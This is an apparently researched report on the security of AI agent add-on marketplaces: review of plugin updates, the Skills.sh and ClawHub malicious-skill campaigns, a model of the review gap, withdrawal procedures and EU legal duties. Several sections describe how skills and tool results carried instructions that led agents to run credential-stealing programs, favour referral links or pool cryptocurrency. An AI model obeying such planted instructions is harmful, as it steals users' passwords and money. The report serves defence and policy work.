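According to OpenAI, new general instructions from a server to the model go live only after the required checks finish without finding a problem in the instructions or holding an update to an existing tool. In the example, the held update to `search` would also delay a new instruction telling the model how to use `create_note`.

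Changes to listing text and bundled skills take longer because the publisher has to upload a new package and send it for review. The old version stays available in the meantime. OpenAI doesn't explain why even a one-sentence change to a skill needs review when a change to a tool description, which the model also reads, needs only the automated checks.

Some plugins also display a small interactive page inside the conversation. The publisher can update the page at the same address without a scan if the change is compatible with what OpenAI has published. However, OpenAI does check changes to the list of domains from which the page may load data. This division seems sensible, because the list limits what a changed page can reach.

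OpenAI's guides give conflicting instructions for moving a server to a new address. The submission guide tells publishers to contact support, whereas the review requirements call for a new plugin if the server's hostname changes. Under either rule, a publisher can't point an approved plugin at a different domain without notifying OpenAI.

### What the daily scan misses

OpenAI acknowledges that server changes take effect before a scan can find or approve them, and that it keeps a copy of each tool's definition but not of the server behind it.

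Because of the first limit, any change to the server's behaviour takes effect before a scan can detect it. If the change also alters a definition, it goes undetected until the next scan, or for about a day. If the definitions stay the same, the scan never detects it. OpenAI lets publishers change server code, live results and business data without a new scan as long as they preserve the published contract, meaning the behaviour described in the definitions. In practice, the publisher decides whether a change preserves that contract.

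Suppose the notes company changes `search_notes` to return the full text of every matching note but doesn't update the description, which still lists only titles and identifiers as output. The next day's scan reports no change because the description matches the stored copy. Somebody would have to run the tool to find the change.

OpenAI is in a good position to do that because it requires publishers to keep the test account and its sample data available for later reviews. But it hasn't committed to repeating the original test cases on a schedule. Repeating them at irregular times would take little effort and would catch a careless change like this one, though it might miss a deliberate one.

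The second limit matters most after something has gone wrong. If a customer complains that `search_notes` showed her another person's notes on 3 December, OpenAI can look up the tool definition that was live that day, but it has to ask the notes company what code ran. It also can't restore last week's server the way a package store could restore last week's package.

### Earlier rules

OpenAI has tried two other arrangements, one much looser for tool definitions and one stricter. In the forum thread *Process for updating plugins*, a developer quoted OpenAI's documentation for its 2023 plugins. ChatGPT fetched the latest list of operations on every request, so changes reached users immediately. OpenAI was stricter about the manifest. If a developer reloaded a plugin from the store after changing its files, OpenAI removed it and required a new submission. The developer who quoted the rules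 concluded that the plugin would be offline during the new review.

Li and colleagues saw those plugins as a high point for security, but under these rules a publisher could change the list of operations between requests.

By August 2026, OpenAI had taken the opposite approach. In *How to surface mcp server updates for an existing plugin*, a developer, jbrodriguez, reported making a small change to one tool description after approval and being unable to get it to appear in ChatGPT, even after deleting and reinstalling the plugin. A staff member replied that this was expected because OpenAI stored tool metadata as a "reviewed snapshot". A change to a name, description, schema or the list of tools needed a new draft, scan, review and publication. Removing or renaming a tool could break the published version, so the staff member advised keeping the old tool working until OpenAI had approved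 its replacement.

Snapshots keep what people use closer to what was reviewed, because the model receives the same definitions that reviewers had when they ran the test cases. Under continuous review, a plugin can drift from the reviewed version one change at a time. The notes plugin could start with two read-only tools and end up with ten, some of which write or delete, without anyone at OpenAI having tried the new ones.

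The drawback of snapshots is that changes must wait for review, and OpenAI gives no estimate of how long that takes. If a badly worded description makes the model call the wrong tool, the problem remains for every user until the review ends. Slow reviews also encourage publishers to make changes that don't need review. A company that can change its server today but must wait weeks to change a description will tend to leave the description out of date.

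Snapshots never covered the server's code either, so the firmer link applied only to text and schemas. Continuous review is probably better for correcting a description or adding an optional field with a narrow purpose. A new tool that deletes, publishes or sends something should go through the same tests as the original plugin, and automated checks shouldn't be enough to release it.

### The same problem on Alexa

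Amazon's voice assistant, Alexa, had the same weakness years earlier. Amazon calls Alexa's third-party apps "skills", but they work more like the notes plugin than like a SKILL.md file. Each one consists of phrases that Alexa recognises and a server that its developer can host anywhere.

Lentzsch, Shah and colleagues collected data on 90,194 unique Alexa skills from seven national stores in January 2020. Their 2021 paper, *Hey Alexa, is this Skill Safe?*, reports that developers had to repeat Amazon's verification if they changed a skill's settings or recognised phrases, but not if they changed the server's code.

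The researchers tested this with their own skill, a trip planner that didn't ask for a phone number during certification. After Amazon published it, they changed the server's code so that the skill asked users for their phone numbers, supposedly to text them the itinerary. They collected no user data with their skills and told Amazon what they had found.

The finding about server changes rests on Amazon's rules and this one skill. The 90,194 skills show how large the stores were, but not how many developers changed their servers to deceive people. Amazon dismissed the claim of a security threat, according to Threatpost (2021).

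*"Are you home alone?" "Yes"* (2020) observed that Amazon didn't vet Alexa skills again for long periods except in special situations, such as when one used offensive words. Seymour and colleagues argued that developers could change so much without Amazon or Google knowing that certification was effectively voluntary.

Seymour and colleagues proposed that platforms run skills on their own hardware so they can detect every modification and recertify the skill. *A Survey on Amazon Alexa Attack Surfaces* (2021) also recommended a new check for every change to a skill's server. Both papers accepted that this would cause delays, and Seymour and colleagues noted that a skill could still fetch unchecked content from an outside service.

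Hosting would help less with the notes plugin than with a trivia game, because a server run by OpenAI would still have to get the notes from the company's own systems.

### Skills that turned malicious after listing

A catalogue can check skills more easily than it can check servers, because it can download a skill's files and compare them with an earlier copy. In July 2026, an attacker changed a group of skills on Skills.sh, the marketplace run by the web company Vercel, and nobody seems to have acted on such a comparison.

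Zenity Labs' *Attackers Target Agents via The Skill Supply Chain* reconstructed the sequence:

- **2 July:** The attacker copied the repository of Paperclip, a popular AI tool, and published the copy under a very similar name.
- **5 July:** Skills.sh showed the first installs. The skill files were still identical to the originals.
- **6 July:** The attacker added malicious code elsewhere in the repository but left the skill files alone.
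- **11 July:** The attacker changed the skills' setup instructions, so that an agent following them would run a program that steals passwords and access keys. The skills were eighth on the marketplace's list of trending skills that day.
- **2 August:** Vercel and GitHub removed the listings and repositories within 12 hours of hearing from Zenity.

A reviewer who read the skill files on 5 July would have been right to approve them. Six days later, the same listings led to different instructions, and the skills kept the popularity they had gained while the files were clean. The new instructions were in a supporting document that the main skill files told the agent to open, so a reviewer who compared only the main files could have missed them.

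The same attacker published two malicious packages on PyPI, and security researchers spotted one in under two hours and the other within an hour. The comparison slightly favors PyPI over Skills.sh, because the packages were malicious from the start. But it suggests that routine monitoring of new versions can work quickly where people have set it up.

Zenity put the total for the whole group at more than 1.7 million installs, based on the marketplace's counters. Someone who installed several of the skills would be counted several times, and the counters include installs from before 11 July. Zenity Labs doesn't know how many people were affected. The Next Web's *Malicious AI ‘skills’ turned agents into credential thieves, at scale* pointed out that Zenity sells security for AI agents, but Vercel and GitHub removed the skills quickly, which is a good reason to believe the main finding.

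In June 2026, AIR demonstrated a related weakness with a harmless skill that relied on outside content, which AIR could change after scanners had cleared the skill. *A fake AI agent skill passed every security scanner* (Constantin, 2026) reports that, by AIR's own count, the skill reached about 26,000 agents.

### Comparing the remedies

| Remedy | What it helps with | What gets past it |
|---|---|---|
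| Pinned definitions and files | Changes to tool definitions and skill files | Changes to server code and fetched content |
| Alerts on change | The same changes, if someone reads the alert | The same as for pinning, plus anything that happens before someone reacts |
| Renewed consent | New access that the client or the connected service can recognise | Misuse of access that the user has already granted |
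| A ban on outside instructions | Skills and descriptions that depend on a page someone can rewrite | Changes to server code, and publishers who ignore the rule |

A client can pin a tool's definition by storing it when the user or her administrator approves the tool. If the server later sends a different definition, the client keeps using the old one or blocks the tool. OpenAI does something similar for its directory when it holds an update, but a client that connects directly to a server outside the directory has to do this itself. For skills, the client would pin the whole folder by hash and check the files it receives against that hash. The Plugin4Shell flaw showed why this check is needed.

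The drawback is that a pinned tool will break if the company stops supporting the old schema.

**Alerts on change** let useful updates through, but someone has to read them. An administrator with 50 plugins could easily get several alerts a day, most of them about punctuation or clearer wording. She needs to see the old and new text side by side, with the riskier changes first. For the notes plugin, those would include a new tool, a new required field, a read-only label that has become false, or a longer limit on `query`. Most users shouldn't get these alerts, because they already approve permission requests without reading them closely.

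**Renewed consent** is a better use of the user's attention. The client wouldn't notify her when the notes company reworded a description, but it would prompt her again when the plugin gained access she hadn't approved. OpenAI's description of continuous review doesn't include this step; a new tool becomes available once it passes the automated checks.

For a remote server, a narrow OAuth scope can partly protect the user from changes made after approval. If her token covers only `notes:read`, a notes server should refuse calls to a new `create_note` tool until she signs in again and approves write access. If she originally approved full access to her account, `create_note` will work immediately, and she may not learn about the tool until she finds a note she didn't write.

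The client can fill that gap by comparing the tools themselves. It could keep a list of what the plugin was able to do when the user installed it, and ask her before the first use of anything outside that list:

> Example Notes can now create notes in your account. When you installed it, it could only search and read them. Allow this?

The client would have to rely on the publisher's labels to write this message, so a dishonest publisher could avoid the message by marking `create_note` as read-only. A directory that has tested the new tool could supply its own label.

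Asking users to renew consent is harder for skills, because they use whatever access the agent already has. The attacker on Skills.sh didn't need a new permission to change the setup instructions. A client could still ask again when an update adds a script, starts using the network or reads passwords, but it would have to detect these changes from the skill's files.

Anthropic's directory policy prohibits add-ons from directing Claude to fetch instructions about its behaviour from external sources. If publishers obey this rule, all of a skill's guidance is in the files that reviewers check, and any change to that guidance has to appear there too.

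The rule still lets add-ons fetch ordinary data but not instructions, and the two can be hard to tell apart. A skill for the notes plugin would be allowed to download a list of folder names, but not to tell Claude to read the company's latest procedure for handling notes from a web page and follow it. A page of "tips for organising notes" might count as either, depending on how the skill told Claude to use it.

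Anthropic also requires publishers to own or control the external resources that their add-ons retrieve, but a publisher can still change those resources after approval. The ban on outside instructions is therefore more useful for handling such changes. A reviewer can often enforce the ban by looking for links in a skill, but this doesn't work for a remote server, whose results may contain new instructions at any time.

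For the notes plugin, an administrator could pin the tool definitions and require new consent whenever the plugin gains a tool that writes or deletes. She would then know about every change to the definition of `search_notes`. To detect changes in the tool's behavior that its definition doesn't reflect, she would have to keep running it on a test account and comparing the results.

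## Measuring the review gap and withdrawing harmful add-ons

The *review gap* is the time during which people can find and use an add-on that hasn't been checked, either because it is new or because its publisher has changed it. When the change is to a remote server's code, the gap may never close. For new listings, an operator can measure the gap and decide how much harm to accept while it lasts. ClawHub's first months show the consequences of not doing this.

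### ClawHub from January to May 2026

ClawHub began with open publication. According to The Hacker News, a publisher needed only a GitHub account that was at least a week old.

The malicious uploads began on 27 January, according to Secure Blink's *open claw marketplace flooded with 341 malicious skills*. It reports at least 14 in the first three days and more than 230 across ClawHub and GitHub by 1 February. On 1 and 2 February, the security company Koi audited all 2,857 skills then on ClawHub and found 341 malicious ones, as it reported in *ClawHavoc 341 malicious clawedbot skills found by the bot they were targeting* (2026). An OpenClaw agent helped with the search, and researcher Oren Yomtov validated every finding.

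The skills were disguised as tools people were likely to look for. Koi counted 111 cryptocurrency tools, 57 YouTube utilities and 28 automatic updaters, plus 29 skills named after ClawHub's own command-line tool or a misspelling of it. Most included instructions to install a supposed prerequisite, which was a program that stole passwords, browser data and cryptocurrency wallets. Because 335 of the skills used nearly identical tactics, Koi treated them as one campaign and called it ClawHavoc.

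OpenClaw first responded by adding a reporting button. Each signed-in user could have up to 20 reports open at a time, and ClawHub automatically hid any skill that more than three users had reported. This method is quick, but four people working together could also use it to hide an honest competitor's skill.

The second response, later in February, was the VirusTotal scanning described earlier, which at first ran only after publication. According to The Hacker News' *Malicious ClawHub Skills* (2026), ClawHub would also rescan every active skill daily, in case a clean one turned malicious.

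By 16 February the catalogue had grown to more than 10,700 skills, and Koi had raised its total to 824. The figure of at least 1,184 at the start of this reference comes from a different count of the campaign.

Scanning didn't stop every malicious skill. Unit 42, the threat research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, studied ClawHub from February to May 2026 and found five malicious skills that ClawHub hadn't blocked. Three led to programs that steal data from Macs. A fourth gave financial advice and told the agent to always use the publisher's referral links. The fifth had agents pool cryptocurrency in its operator's wallet as part of a scheme to profit from a new token. Unit 42 reported all five, and OpenClaw deleted them and banned the accounts.

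Another security company, JFrog, had already disclosed one of the five in March, but people could still download it in mid-May, at least six weeks later. This is a worse failure than a missed detection because JFrog had already found the problem.

Unit 42 doesn't say how many skills it examined, so the five it reported can't be used to estimate how many ClawHub's scanners missed. Palo Alto Networks sells protection against such skills, and its products now include one from Koi, so the same commercial interest lies behind both sets of findings. OpenClaw deleted all five skills, which is better evidence that they were harmful.

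### Why the audits disagree

The 341 skills Koi flagged made up 11.9% of the catalogue. *ClawdPwned*, an audit presented at a workshop at the 2026 ICLR machine-learning conference, found only 49 likely malicious skills among 2,556, or 1.9%.

Timing may explain part of the difference. Most of the malicious skills arrived within a week, so an audit a few days earlier or just after a clean-up would have missed many of them. The smaller collection in *ClawdPwned* is consistent with either timing.

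The two audits also looked for different things. Koi mainly found hundreds of near-copies from one campaign, which would be a single case if an auditor counted campaigns instead of skills. *ClawdPwned* judged skills against the OWASP LLM Top 10, a standard list of security risks in applications built on language models. The malicious skills it found include one that collects full credit card details and makes purchases by itself, and another that uses multiple accounts to manipulate Reddit votes. None of the five skills it names appears on Koi's list of 341. The smaller count therefore includes skills that the larger one leaves out, and the true total in early February was probably higher than either.

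A third source of confusion is the difference between malicious and vulnerable skills. A malicious skill does harm on purpose, while a vulnerable one has a flaw that may expose its users or let someone else harm them. Digital Applied's *OpenClaw ClawHub Security* (2026) reports that the security company Snyk found 283 of 3,984 skills (7.1%) exposing passwords or access keys, and describes this as insecure design. That figure doesn't belong in a malware count, though both can appear under a headline about dangerous skills.

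The label makes a large difference in ClawHub's own data. In the snapshot that Koc and colleagues took on 31 May, ClawHub's automated review had classified 25,504 skills as suspicious but only 206 as malicious.

| Audit | Date | What it counted | Result | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Koi | 1–2 February 2026 | Malicious skills | 341 of 2,857 | 11.9% |
| Koi, update | 16 February 2026 | Malicious skills found so far | 824 of about 10,700 | 7.7% |
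| *ClawdPwned* | Early 2026 | Likely malicious skills | 49 of 2,556 | 1.9% |
| Snyk, via Digital Applied | By 6 February 2026 | Skills that expose credentials | 283 of 3,984 | 7.1% |
| Koc and colleagues | 31 May 2026 | Automated verdict of "malicious" | 206 of 67,453 | 0.3% |
| Koc and colleagues | 31 May 2026 | Automated verdict of "suspicious" | 25,504 of 67,453 | 37.8% |

The reported malware rate on ClawHub fell from 11.9% to 0.3% in four months. Some of that fall is probably real, since OpenClaw had removed many of the early skills and blocked others. But the catalogue had also grown more than twentyfold, and automated verdicts don't include malware the scanners missed. For example, ClawHub's automated audits had passed some of Unit 42's five skills.

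None of these audits measured how many people installed the malicious skills while they were available. To work that out, an operator has to combine the number of malicious skills with how long each stayed up and how often people installed it.

### A model of the gap

Suppose a catalogue starts with no backlog, receives 500 submissions a day and can review 300 a day in order of arrival. The submission rate is realistic, as Koi's two totals imply that ClawHub gained more than 500 skills a day in early February. At half an hour per review, 300 reviews a day would take about 19 people working full time.

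After 30 days:

backlog = (500 − 300) × 30 = 6,000 entries

wait for a new entry = 6,000 ÷ 300 = 20 days

If the catalogue lists entries before reviewing them, people can install malicious ones during those 20 days. Suppose that 1% of submissions are malicious and each gains 40 installs a day. One day's submissions then include five malicious entries:

harmful installs before review = 5 × 40 × 20 = 4,000

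If the catalogue reviews entries before listing them, nobody installs a harmful one, provided that reviewers recognise all five. But the other 495 publishers also have to wait. If the notes company submitted its plugin on day 30, nobody could install it until day 50, and a competitor in a catalogue without prior review would have nearly three weeks' head start.

The wait also grows by two-thirds of a day every day. By day 90 it reaches 60 days, and one day's submissions cause 12,000 harmful installs. Raising capacity to 500 reviews a day, or about 31 reviewers, would stop the backlog from growing but wouldn't clear it. With 6,000 entries still in the queue, a new one would wait 12 days.

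Harmful installs rise in proportion to the share of malicious submissions, and the audits disagree about that share. One day's submissions would cause about 48,000 harmful installs at Koi's 11.9%, but about 1,200 at the 0.3% from the May snapshot. An operator who doesn't know the share can still shorten the wait, which reduces the harm by the same proportion at either figure.

### Narrowing the gap without more reviewers

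An operator can change the order of reviews, limit how far an unreviewed add-on spreads, or both.

**Review by risk.** Suppose software picks out the 20% of submissions that could do the most damage, such as skills that can both use passwords and send data out, and this group contains four of the five malicious entries. Reviewers can check these 100 entries within a day and have 200 reviews left for the other 400. The backlog still reaches 6,000, but it now consists of lower-risk entries, and a new one waits 30 days. The four malicious entries in the high-risk group cause 160 harmful installs and the fifth malicious entry causes 1,200, for a total of 1,360.

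This depends on how well the software sorts entries by risk. If the risky group contained only half of the malicious entries, the total would be 3,100, not much better than reviewing in order of arrival. A fixed rule also gives attackers a reason to make their skills look low-risk, so reviewers should still check a random sample of the remaining entries.

If the catalogue capped each unreviewed entry at 50 installs, the five malicious ones would be installed at most 250 times in total. Honest publishers could still find their first users and fix early bugs. Reaching the cap could also move an entry up the review queue, because checking a popular, unreviewed add-on is a good use of a reviewer's time.

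The cap has to cover groups of entries as well as single ones. With a cap of 50 installs per skill, ClawHavoc's 335 skills could still have gained 16,750 installs. An operator could make all entries from the same publisher share one cap, and do the same for near-identical entries from different publishers. It could also require publishers to verify their identity, since an attacker can easily open several accounts. The cap only limits installs through the catalogue, so people could still download the same files directly from GitHub.

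Until a new add-on has been reviewed, the catalogue could show it to people who search for it by name but keep it off the front page and out of the assistant's suggestions. If three-quarters of installs came from those places, each malicious entry would gain ten installs a day instead of 40, and the five would cause 1,000 installs in total. The true share will vary, but an operator can look it up in its own records. This is the easiest of the three measures to justify, because an assistant has no good reason to recommend something that nobody has checked. It won't stop attackers who bring in users through links on other sites.

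The measures work better together. The catalogue could hold the riskiest fifth of add-ons until review and list the rest immediately, with a cap and without suggestions.

| Policy | Harmful installs from one day's submissions | Cost to honest publishers |
|---|---|---|
| List first, review in order of arrival | 4,000 | None |
| Review everything first | 0 | 20 days' wait |
| List first, review by risk | 1,360 | None |
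| List first, cap of 50 | 250 | Growth stops at 50 installs until review |
| List first, no suggestions | 1,000 | A slower start |
| Hold the riskiest fifth; cap the rest and don't suggest them | 50 | One day's wait for a fifth of them; limited growth for the others |

All of these figures assume that review catches every malicious entry. ClawHub now relies on automated checks that must finish before a release becomes available, which removes most of the queue but makes missed entries more important. If a scanner caught 87% of malicious entries, as SkillDetonate did in tests, an average of 0.65 a day would get through. If each stayed up for six weeks, like the skill JFrog disclosed, one day's submissions would still cause about 1,100 harmful installs. Removing malicious entries faster would then do more good than shortening the queue.

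### DeepSeek's planned store

On 5 November 2026, the Chinese AI company DeepSeek announced plans for an official plugin marketplace for Harness, its open-source agent application. TechNode's *DeepSeek plans official plugin marketplace as Harness daily users reach 1.54 million* (2026) reported that there were about 35,000 third-party plugins and that roughly 60% of active users had created or installed at least one. The Business Times' *DeepSeek’s AI agent platform hits 1.54 million daily users* describes 60% of users as building one. That looks like a mistake, because IT之家's Chinese-language report, *DeepSeek Harness*, also refers to creating or installing.

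The 35,000 plugins already exist, but DeepSeek hasn't said how many its store will accept, and many may not work. In *DeepSeek Harness 的插件体验短板*, the Chinese technology site 雷峰网 examined the ecosystem on 25 August and found about 11,000 GitHub repositories labelled as Harness plugins, but fewer than 1,000 usable plugins. Anyone can put the label on any repository. The fourth-ranked labelled repository was a résumé generator from 2020, six years older than Harness. If DeepSeek's figure relies on the same label, it is a poor measure of how much software reviewers would have to check.

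DeepSeek has promised to improve plugin security, but the announcement and the coverage of it contain no rules on who will check plugins, what the checks will cover or whether they will happen before listing. Exame's *DeepSeek Harness chega a 1,54 milhão de usuários por dia* (2026) reported on 9 November that the store had no launch date, so the rules may not exist yet. Meanwhile, DeepSeek's *Safe Use Policy* tells users to install only plugins that come from trusted sources and "have been reviewed". It doesn't specify by whom, so most users have no way to follow the advice.

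Users of the desktop version can already install plugins by typing in the name of an npm package, according to IT之家's *DeepSeek Harness 桌面端预览版 v0.2 发布，支持插件安装与自动化任务*. 智东西's *DeepSeek Harness不可错过的12款神器！还有崔添翼推荐的* (2026) reports that they can also switch on an experimental feature that installs plugins from third-party indexes. The most downloaded plugin in August was an unofficial marketplace. 雷峰网 also found that Harness's read-only setting didn't restrict plugins, so an installed plugin could read the user's API key. DeepSeek may have fixed this since, but if not, each unreviewed plugin can do a lot of damage.

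Since Harness launched on 13 August, an average of about 420 plugins have appeared each day. If DeepSeek moved all 35,000 into its store and reviewed 300 a day, it would need almost four months to review them once, and at the current rate about 49,000 more would arrive in that time. ClawHub was much smaller, with fewer than 3,000 skills, when Koi found the first 341 malicious ones. DeepSeek would do better to open with a few hundred reviewed plugins and leave the rest in the community's indexes until it can check them.

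### Withdrawing an add-on

Rejecting a malicious entry after 20 days doesn't undo the installs it has gained. Removing a server from the MCP Registry also doesn't disconnect its existing users.

Suppose someone discovers that the notes company has been copying its users' searches to an advertiser. Fully withdrawing an add-on takes five steps, and their effects differ between a remote server and a malicious skill on the user's own machine.

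| Step | Notes plugin with a remote server | Malicious skill |
|---|---|---|
| Delist it | Stops new installs from this catalogue, but existing connections keep working | Stops new downloads from this catalogue, but existing copies keep working |
| Block it in the client | The client refuses to call the notes server | The client refuses to load files with a known hash, though an edited copy has a different hash |
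| Revoke its tokens | Ends the access that the user approved | Ends access through any tokens the skill copied, but not through stolen passwords |
| Notify users | Explains where their searches went | Tells them which passwords and keys to replace |
| Remove local copies | Achieves little, because the package contains only an address | Deletes the skill, but not programs that it has already installed |

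Blocking in the client should usually come first. It protects existing users within hours if clients regularly fetch a list of blocked add-ons, and the operator can reverse it if the report was wrong. Like an allowlist, a block should match the server's address or the skill's hash instead of a name. It also has to reach every client that can load the add-on, because a block in ChatGPT wouldn't protect someone who had connected Claude to the same server.

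Revoking tokens depends on who issued them. The notes company may run its own authorization server, so the company under suspicion would be the one revoking access. The client can delete its copy of the token and stop sending searches, but the company still has every note in its own systems. If an unrelated developer had written the plugin, the notes service could cut off that developer's access completely. If a skill may have stolen passwords, the user has to change them herself, preferably from another device.

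To notify the right people, someone has to know who installed the add-on. The MCP Registry doesn't run the client, so the maker of the client is usually in a better position. The message should give the dates, the data involved and anything the user still has to do:

> We have blocked Example Notes. Between 3 and 9 December, it sent the words you searched for to an advertising company. We have found no sign that it sent the notes themselves. We can't recover what it has already sent. You can end its access by opening your notes account and disconnecting this assistant.

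A general security notice on the catalogue's website wouldn't have the same effect, because few people check the page of a plugin they installed months ago.

Local copies are the hardest to deal with. Koi's Clawdex tool checks installed skills against Koi's list of malicious ones. However, Clawdex is itself a skill, and by 16 February Koi had found fake security scanners among ClawHub's malicious skills, so users need to check that they have the real Clawdex. In Harness, users can disable or uninstall plugins from a management page. If DeepSeek adds no way to block a harmful plugin remotely, each user will have to hear about the problem and act on it.

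Deleting a harmful skill's files may not stop all of its activity. Unit 42 reports that some of the early ClawHub skills set up scheduled tasks that kept contacting the attacker after the user had removed the skill. A client could look for such tasks when it withdraws a skill, but it should first store a copy of the files where the agent can't load them, because investigators may need the copy to work out what the skill did.

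The right response also depends on whether the add-on is malicious or vulnerable. If a flaw in `search_notes` let customers read each other's notes, the operator could block the plugin until the company fixed it and then restore it. If the company had deliberately sold the searches, the operator should suspend everything the company publishes.

### Figures that operators should publish

A catalogue's operator should publish at least three figures on its review gap, with definitions that others can check. A user or a regulator can't judge the gap from a statement that the operator reviews add-ons promptly.

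*Time to first review* runs from submission until someone completes the first check. The average for finished reviews can be much shorter than the wait a new submission will face. By day 30 in the model, reviewers have finished the 9,000 entries that arrived in the first 18 days. Those entries waited six days on average, and the most recent waited 12. An entry submitted on day 30 will wait 20. The operator should therefore publish the size of the backlog and the expected wait for new entries. It should also report automated and human reviews separately, because including one-minute automated scans could make the reported time much shorter.

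*Installs before review* measures how many people the gap exposes. The operator should publish the total for all entries and a separate total for those it later removed as malicious. In the model, each malicious entry gains 800 installs before its review. Ten entries with 20 installs each are a much smaller problem than one with 50,000, so the operator should also publish the highest number for a single entry. It also needs to state whether it counts people or downloads.

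*Time to removal* can be measured from several dates, and the choice can hide most of the delay. Vercel and GitHub took down the malicious skills on Skills.sh within 12 hours of hearing from Zenity, but 22 days after the attacker had changed them. For the skill that JFrog disclosed in March, counting from Unit 42's later report would leave out at least six weeks. An operator should publish the time to removal from both the malicious release and the first credible report. It should also record when clients blocked the add-on, since delisting doesn't protect existing users. When OpenClaw introduced scanning, it promised a formal process for security reports with defined response times. Publishing the actual times beside those targets would let outsiders check whether it meets them.

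An operator can speed up reviews and removals by checking less, so it should also publish how many malicious add-ons outsiders found after its review had passed them, and how many removals it reversed on appeal. If outsiders find more malicious add-ons as reviews get faster, reviewers are probably missing more, and if reversals rise as removals get faster, the operator is probably taking down more legitimate add-ons.

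## Assigning legal and institutional duties

Someone has to answer for the damage a harmful add-on does before it is blocked. That could be the publisher, the catalogue's operator, the client's maker or the organisation that enabled the add-on. EU law gives each of them some duties, but its rules on platforms and software weren't written with agent add-ons in mind, and how they apply to catalogues is largely untested.

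### The forwarded invoice

*If an Agent Extension Can Act as You, Marketplaces Need Minimum Duties* (Bouzoukas, 2026) describes a small finance team that uses an agent to sort invoice emails, extract totals and save attachments. Someone installs an add-on meant to reconcile the invoices. It requests wide access to the team's email and files, which the job seems to justify. A week later, a supplier calls because the automation has forwarded a confidential attachment.

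The team can't tell which add-on ran or what it sent. The marketplace can't confirm who published the add-on, whether it changed after installation, or whether disabling it would stop it. Without those facts, nobody can assign blame fairly, because the same leak could have several causes:

| What the records show | Who should answer first |
|---|---|
| The add-on's code sent attachments to its publisher | The publisher, who wrote the code |
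| The add-on was honest, but the model followed instructions planted in an invoice | The client's maker, who could have required confirmation before a file left the company |
| The operator received a credible report a week earlier and did nothing | The operator, for the harm after the report |
| An administrator let the add-on send email without confirmation, though the job only required reading it | The organisation, for the access it gave |

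Several rows can apply to the same incident. If the publisher was malicious and the operator ignored a report on Monday, the publisher should be responsible for every stolen invoice, and the operator should also be responsible for those stolen after Monday. Contracts and national law may divide the liability differently, but a court would need the same facts.

### Bouzoukas's minimum duties

Bouzoukas argues that a marketplace isn't ready to distribute add-ons at scale unless its own records can settle four questions:

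- What ran?
- What access did it have at the time?
- What did it change?
- When did it stop?

To make that possible, Bouzoukas proposes six minimum duties for marketplaces:

1. Verify who published each add-on, track its versions and detect changes.
2. Disclose in plain language what the add-on can access and do, and give it only the permissions it needs by default.
3. Run sensitive actions in a limited mode by default, with controls that prevent rapid, repeated high-risk changes.
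4. Show users a readable history of what ran, what access it used and what changed.
5. Keep a working kill switch for a whole add-on or a single permission.
6. Remove abusive add-ons within a stated time and notify the people affected.

Marketplaces would also publish figures on coverage and response times, backed by records that independent reviewers could sample.

The proposal is an opinion piece, with no trial or cost estimate to support it. Its main weakness is that it makes marketplaces responsible for some records that many of them can't keep. Tool calls go through the client, not the MCP Registry, so the client's maker can log what ran and with what access, but the registry can't. If the add-on uses a remote server, only the publisher knows what happened to an attachment after it arrived.

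OpenAI runs both a directory and a client, so it could carry out most of the six duties itself. The operator of an independent catalogue would need help from the maker of every client that reads it. Splitting the duties makes more sense. The client's maker would record calls and restrict risky actions, and the catalogue's operator would keep the history of versions and reviews.

An investigator could then combine the two sets of records. For the finance team, the client's log might show that a tool called `forward_attachment` sent a file to an outside address on Tuesday at 10:14. The catalogue's history might show that the tool first appeared on Monday and passed only an automated check. Both records would have to identify the tool definition in the same way, for example by its hash.

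### Cost, privacy and power

Critics could object that these duties would drive out small publishers. Someone who shares a free unit converter may not want to submit identity documents or maintain an incident process. Most of the six duties fall on the marketplace, but its operator could shift the burden to publishers by charging fees or requiring longer forms.

The logs also create a privacy problem. A full record of the finance team's calls would contain the confidential invoices the team wants to protect, and it would let an employer monitor its staff. The log should therefore record the tool, version, time, permission and destination, but not the contents of each call. It should stay in the customer's account and expire after a fixed period, and the marketplace should receive only the entries relevant to a complaint.

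Large operators could also gain power. Bouzoukas accepts that minimum standards can shut out competitors if compliance becomes a proprietary badge, but argues that the six duties are basic enough for smaller marketplaces to meet and outsiders to verify. This is convincing for access disclosures but less so for the kill switch. A small marketplace can't make ChatGPT stop calling a server, and OpenAI could use its own switch against a competitor's plugin. Publishers therefore need to be given reasons when their plugins are disabled, and a right of appeal.

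The best reply to all three objections is to scale an add-on's duties with how many people use it and what it can access. A unit converter that can't use files or the network might need only a traceable account and a button for reporting it. The notes plugin reads private data, so it should also have a verified publisher and an activity record. An add-on that reads email and sends files should meet all six duties from its first user, because a single installation can leak a company's invoices. Once it had thousands of users, the operator could owe them a human review and a guaranteed response time.

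EU law already scales some duties, mostly by company size. Company size is a poor guide to risk in AI tool marketplaces, since two people can publish an add-on with access to thousands of mailboxes.

### The EU Digital Services Act

The Digital Services Act (Regulation 2022/2065; European Parliament, *Digital Services Act*, 2022) covers online intermediaries that serve people in the EU, wherever the intermediary is based. Under the text published by the Council of the European Union, an *online platform* stores information at the request of the people who provide it and makes it available to the public.

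OpenAI's directory and ClawHub seem to fit this definition, because publishers submit listings to both. Skills.sh is harder to classify, since it can list a skill without a request from the author. The MCP Registry may fall outside the Act altogether, because the Act applies to services that providers normally offer for payment and the registry is a free service from an open-source project.

The Act doesn't oblige operators to review add-ons before listing them. Article 8 rules out any general duty to monitor what users upload. Under Article 6, a host isn't liable for illegal content it doesn't know about, provided it acts quickly once it finds out. An operator doesn't lose this protection just by scanning listings in good faith.

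**Notice and action.** Article 16 requires hosts of every size to let anyone report illegal content electronically. The notice should explain why the content is illegal, give its exact location and normally identify the sender. The host must confirm receipt and decide promptly and diligently. The host is treated as knowing about the illegal content if the notice would let a diligent host recognise the illegality without a detailed legal examination. A notice from the finance team with evidence of the forwarding could therefore end the operator's protection. A report about a security flaw might not, because a badly written add-on can be dangerous without being illegal.

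The EU's Digital Services Act also gives publishers some protection, even from an operator like OpenAI, whose own rules allow removal without notice. Where the Act applies, Article 17 requires a host to give clear and specific reasons if it removes or demotes a listing for illegality or a breach of its terms. Larger platforms must accept complaints about such decisions for at least six months, and can't use software alone to decide those complaints.

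**Recommender transparency.** Article 27 requires platforms to state in their terms which criteria matter most in their recommendations and why. The definition of a recommender system includes the order of search results, so it would cover a directory's rankings. A bare list of signals, like the one OpenAI gave for its suggestions in December 2025, wouldn't be enough. The Act doesn't require a record of each suggestion. It is unclear whether a suggestion in the middle of a conversation counts as part of the platform's interface. A model's choice between two installed tools, made without telling the user, probably doesn't count because the user sees no recommendation.

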